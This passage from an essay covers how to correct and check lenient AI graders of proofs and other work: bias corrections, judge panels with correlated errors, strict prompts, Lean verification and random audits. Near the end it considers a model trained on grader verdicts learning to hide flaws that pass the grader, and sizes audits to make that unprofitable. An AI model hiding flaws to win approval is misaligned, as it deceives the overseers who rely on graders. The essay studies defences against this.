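Suppose an organizer estimates *U* at 40% from planted errors, but the real errors are subtler and the reviewer passes 60% of the work containing them. If half the real work is sound, the reviewer passes 78% of it overall. The correction lowers this to 68%, which is still 18 points above the true 50%.

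Dividing by *S* − *U* magnifies such mistakes. For the lenient reviewer, *S* − *U* is 0.56, so an error of one point in the numerator becomes 1.8 points in the answer. For Llama 4 Maverick grading university proofs, *S* − *U* was about 0.23, so the same error would become more than 4 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can badly distort a comparison between two models. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. It passed Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than Qwen's wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points.

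| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key (the true lead) | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction, and the true value fell far outside its interval. Using separate rates removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

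PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from experts' grades on a sample of each model's own answers. If experts find 73% of a sample sound and the grader passes 82% of it, the simplest version subtracts the 9-point difference from the grader's pass rate on the full batch, so 80% becomes 71%. PPI++ also adjusts the weight of the grader's verdicts, giving them little when the grader is poor. It was the only method that picked the right model here, though it exaggerated that model's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting *S* and *U* separately for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if they differ.

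Adding more calibration items doesn't solve this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a comparison using 288 audited answers and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on the audit's error rates holding for the 300 answers of interest.

Other methods have trade-offs too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrated a judge's numerical scores instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts, and got intervals nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's. But when the share of good answers in the calibration set differed from the share in the real work, its estimates were off by as much as 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's stayed within 1 point on average.

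Organizers should recalibrate whenever the AI system that produces the work changes. In the SWE-bench study of 35 agent submissions, judges were more likely to accept a failed change if it came from a stronger agent, so *U* may rise after an upgrade even if the judge stays the same.

### Requiring several approvals

The correction improves the estimate for a batch but leaves the unsound work in it. Requiring more than one approval lets less of that work through. If two independent reviewers with the lenient reviewer's approval rates must both approve, 0.4² = 16% of unsound work passes and 0.96² = 92% of sound work does.

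| Rule | Sound work passed | Unsound work passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 96% | 40% |
| Two of three | 99.5% | 35% |
| Both of two | 92% | 16% |
| All three | 88% | 6% |

A majority vote hardly helps against leniency, while unanimity helps a great deal, provided that the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

Now suppose that 30% of the unsound work has flaws that none of the reviewers can recognize. Each reviewer still passes 40% of unsound work overall, so they pass one in seven of the rest. Requiring two approvals then lets through 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)², or about 31%, of the unsound work instead of 16%. Adding more reviewers can't bring that share below 30%, because they would all miss the same flaws.

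AI graders share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labeled. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*],

where *c* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *c* at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so the human majority isn't always right. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the three most similar pairs of judges were each from two different companies.

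In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared voting rules on 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. Three inexpensive models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) graded each proof using a reference solution, and a human grade of 6 or 7 out of 7 counted as a pass. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested stricter panels while building a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model each judged a proof eight times without a reference solution, and a proof counted as correct if it received full marks from a jury of three other AI models. The rates for Grayzel's study are calculated from its published figures.

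| Study | Approvals required | Unsound proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel | 2 of 3 | 16% | 9% |
| Grayzel | 3 of 3 | 7% | 22% |
| Moshkov and colleagues | 12 of 16 | 25% | 31% |
| Moshkov and colleagues | 14 of 16 | 17% | 59% |
| Moshkov and colleagues | 16 of 16 | 1% | 81% |

The two studies aren't comparable, partly because Moshkov and colleagues deliberately included many difficult proofs. But in both, each reduction in false acceptances came with more false rejections. Grayzel's unanimity and majority rules agreed with the human graders about equally often overall (88% and 86%), as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone (87%). On a second set of 435 proofs, the unanimity rule rejected 41% of the sound proofs.

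If Grayzel's three graders had erred independently, about 3 of the 659 failed proofs would have passed all three, but 45 did. The graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 had human grades of 4 or 5, so some of the excess comes from rounding up. Moshkov and colleagues' panel made a clearer error when it passed a proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and whose answer is refuted by a counterexample. That proof got full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more by a third version of Nemotron.

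Moshkov and colleagues had a good reason to accept an 81% false rejection rate, though it would not justify a journal rejecting four in five sound papers. Their system stopped looking for a solution once a proof passed, so a false acceptance ended the search, while a rejected proof could still be improved. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

### Stricter instructions

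Telling one grader to be strict is cheaper than adding graders. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote 12 prompts to help GPT-OSS-120B find errors. Under the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", the model had to assume that a proof was wrong and fail it if any step was in doubt. With this prompt, it correctly identified the error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. With at least one of the 12 prompts, it identified the error in 137, though the agent had refined the prompts on these same proofs.

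When used alone, the prompts led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Another prompt, which required step-by-step checking, brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but largely by making them reject more proofs, correct or not, so these prompts mostly change how strict a grader is.

A different prompt, called "Proof Repair", tells the model to try repairing the proof and to fail it if it needs any repairs. This is meant to address models' tendency to supply a missing argument themselves and then pass the proof as if the argument had been there.

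Naik and colleagues then combined eight prompts, running one of them five times, and passed a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favorable. With this rule, GPT-OSS-120B passed 14% of flawed proofs and failed 14% of correct ones, both lower rates than with its best single prompt. Running one prompt 12 times worked less well. Varied prompts can therefore help a grader tell correct proofs from flawed ones, though GPT-5.2 passed only 5% of flawed proofs with a single prompt.

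The false rejections in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) resemble those of other AI graders, which fail proofs for leaving out a routine step or using a different but equivalent convention. A rubric that lists permitted omissions and equivalent conventions would probably prevent some false rejections of both kinds.

### Graders that certify or decline

A grader can also certify only the answers it can support and decline the rest. Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, works this way, and they ran it on leading models. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues ran it on smaller open-weight models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026).

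| Questions | First answers that were right | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 35% | 88% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49% | 21% | 95% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 97% | 87% | 98.5% |

On GPQA, about 169 of 300 first answers were right, but only 92 attempts ended with a certified right answer, so at least 45% of the right first answers were lost. On AIME, at least 59% were lost. MATH-500 had little room for improvement because nearly every first answer was right.

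Most of the declines happened before a judge saw the argument. In a diagnostic run of 100 problems, 12 crashed or stalled, and in 52 of the other 88 the model failed to write the argument in the required form. Counting those as rejections would make the judges look much stricter than they were.

A certificate also did not guarantee sound reasoning. Another AI model audited the 105 certified GPQA answers without the answer key and rejected the argument in 25 cases where the answer was right. No person checked those audits. Answers whose certificates relied on an added assumption, such as a choice of units, were right 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the other certified answers.

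Gupta and colleagues also tried a simpler method on GPQA. They had the model answer each question eight times and kept an answer only when enough of the attempts agreed. At the same coverage and with about the same amount of generated text, 83% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 88% for Theoria. The difference is within the margin of error.

### What machine-checked proof settles

A computer can remove nearly all doubt about whether a mathematical proof is valid. The proof checker Lean does this with a small core program called the kernel. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that dozens of people rebuilt the proof within a day and several independently written checkers accepted it. No referee had read it, and Alpöge had published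 only a four-page note with it.

The kernel determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and anyone can list the axioms the proof uses, but the kernel can't determine whether the statement means what mathematicians intended.

The Riemann hypothesis is an example. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so it assigned one that nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, an early version of the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their work, including a formal statement of the hypothesis.

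Experts had agreed on this statement before anyone had a proof, which helped, because a statement written by the author of the proof needs more scrutiny. Reviewers can also test a statement by deriving familiar consequences from it. For example, Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, connected the new theorem to known inequalities about whole numbers that don't involve the zeta function's zeros.

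Formalizing a proof can also expose a gap that a human reviewer only suspects. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it was probably wrong but didn't look for the error, and advised him to put it into Lean. To do that, Fukui had to write out a claim that his paper had used without proving. His proof needed a certain formula never to take a square value, but he had shown only that it isn't the square of another formula. For example, *t*² + 1 isn't the square of another formula, but it equals 1, a square, when *t* is 0.

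People still have to decide whether a theorem matters and who deserves credit for it. The importance of the Riemann hypothesis was clear without a referee, but most theorems aren't famous. Credit is harder to decide. According to Alpöge, Claude proposed the decisive choice in the proof, and Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Other people will eventually explain the proof.

Requiring a Lean proof would also reject sound work that nobody has formalized. Systems that use Lean to check ordinary written proofs make a milder version of this error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes one that very rarely passed a bad proof but marked 15 of 56 fully correct proofs (27%) as wrong or incomplete. And Lean's kernel can't settle the facts in a diagnosis or a legal memo.

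### Random audits

For most work, the best check on a lenient reviewer is to have experts re-examine a random sample of what the reviewer accepted. The sample has to be random because experts who pick suspicious cases will miss convincing errors. The experts shouldn't see the original verdict, which could sway them.

If a share *v* of the accepted work is unsound, an audit needs about 3/*v* pieces for a 95% chance of including at least one unsound piece, by the earlier formula for inherited flaws. An organization that wants to notice when more than 2% of its accepted work is unsound needs to audit about 150 pieces. If it accepts 2,000 pieces a month and wants to know within the month, it should audit 7.5% of them. If it can wait three months, 2.5% is enough. A larger organization can audit at a lower rate, because precision depends on the number of pieces audited and hardly at all on the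 share.

An audit can also prevent harm by catching a flawed piece before someone uses it. Suppose 4.4% of accepted work is unsound, auditors catch 90% of flaws, and each flaw would cost $5,000. Auditing a piece then saves about $198 on average. If an audit costs $100, the organization should audit everything. If it costs $500, the organization should audit only enough to monitor the error rate. Since the harm varies from piece to piece, it often makes sense to audit all high-stakes work and a small sample of the rest.

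When developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, audits can also remove the incentive to hide flaws. Suppose a hidden flaw that passes the grader earns 1 point if no audit catches it and loses 9 points if one does, much like negative marking for wrong answers, while admitting the flaw earns nothing. Hiding flaws then loses points on average if audits catch more than a tenth of the hidden flaws that pass. If auditors notice 80% of the flaws in the work they examine, the developer has to audit more than 12.5% of passed work.

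Auditors can also be wrong, and AI auditors may miss the same errors as the original grader. For example, both the Nemotron panel and the separate AI jury overrated the system's solutions to two IMO problems. Calibration items can show how much the auditors miss and how strict they are.

Auditing some rejected work is also useful, because false rejections otherwise stay hidden. In the batch of 1,000 where the lenient reviewer passed 800, about 114 of the accepted pieces would be unsound and about 29 of the 200 rejected pieces would be sound. The organizer could estimate those numbers by randomly auditing both groups, then use them to calculate *S* and *U* for the real work, without assuming that separate calibration items resemble it.
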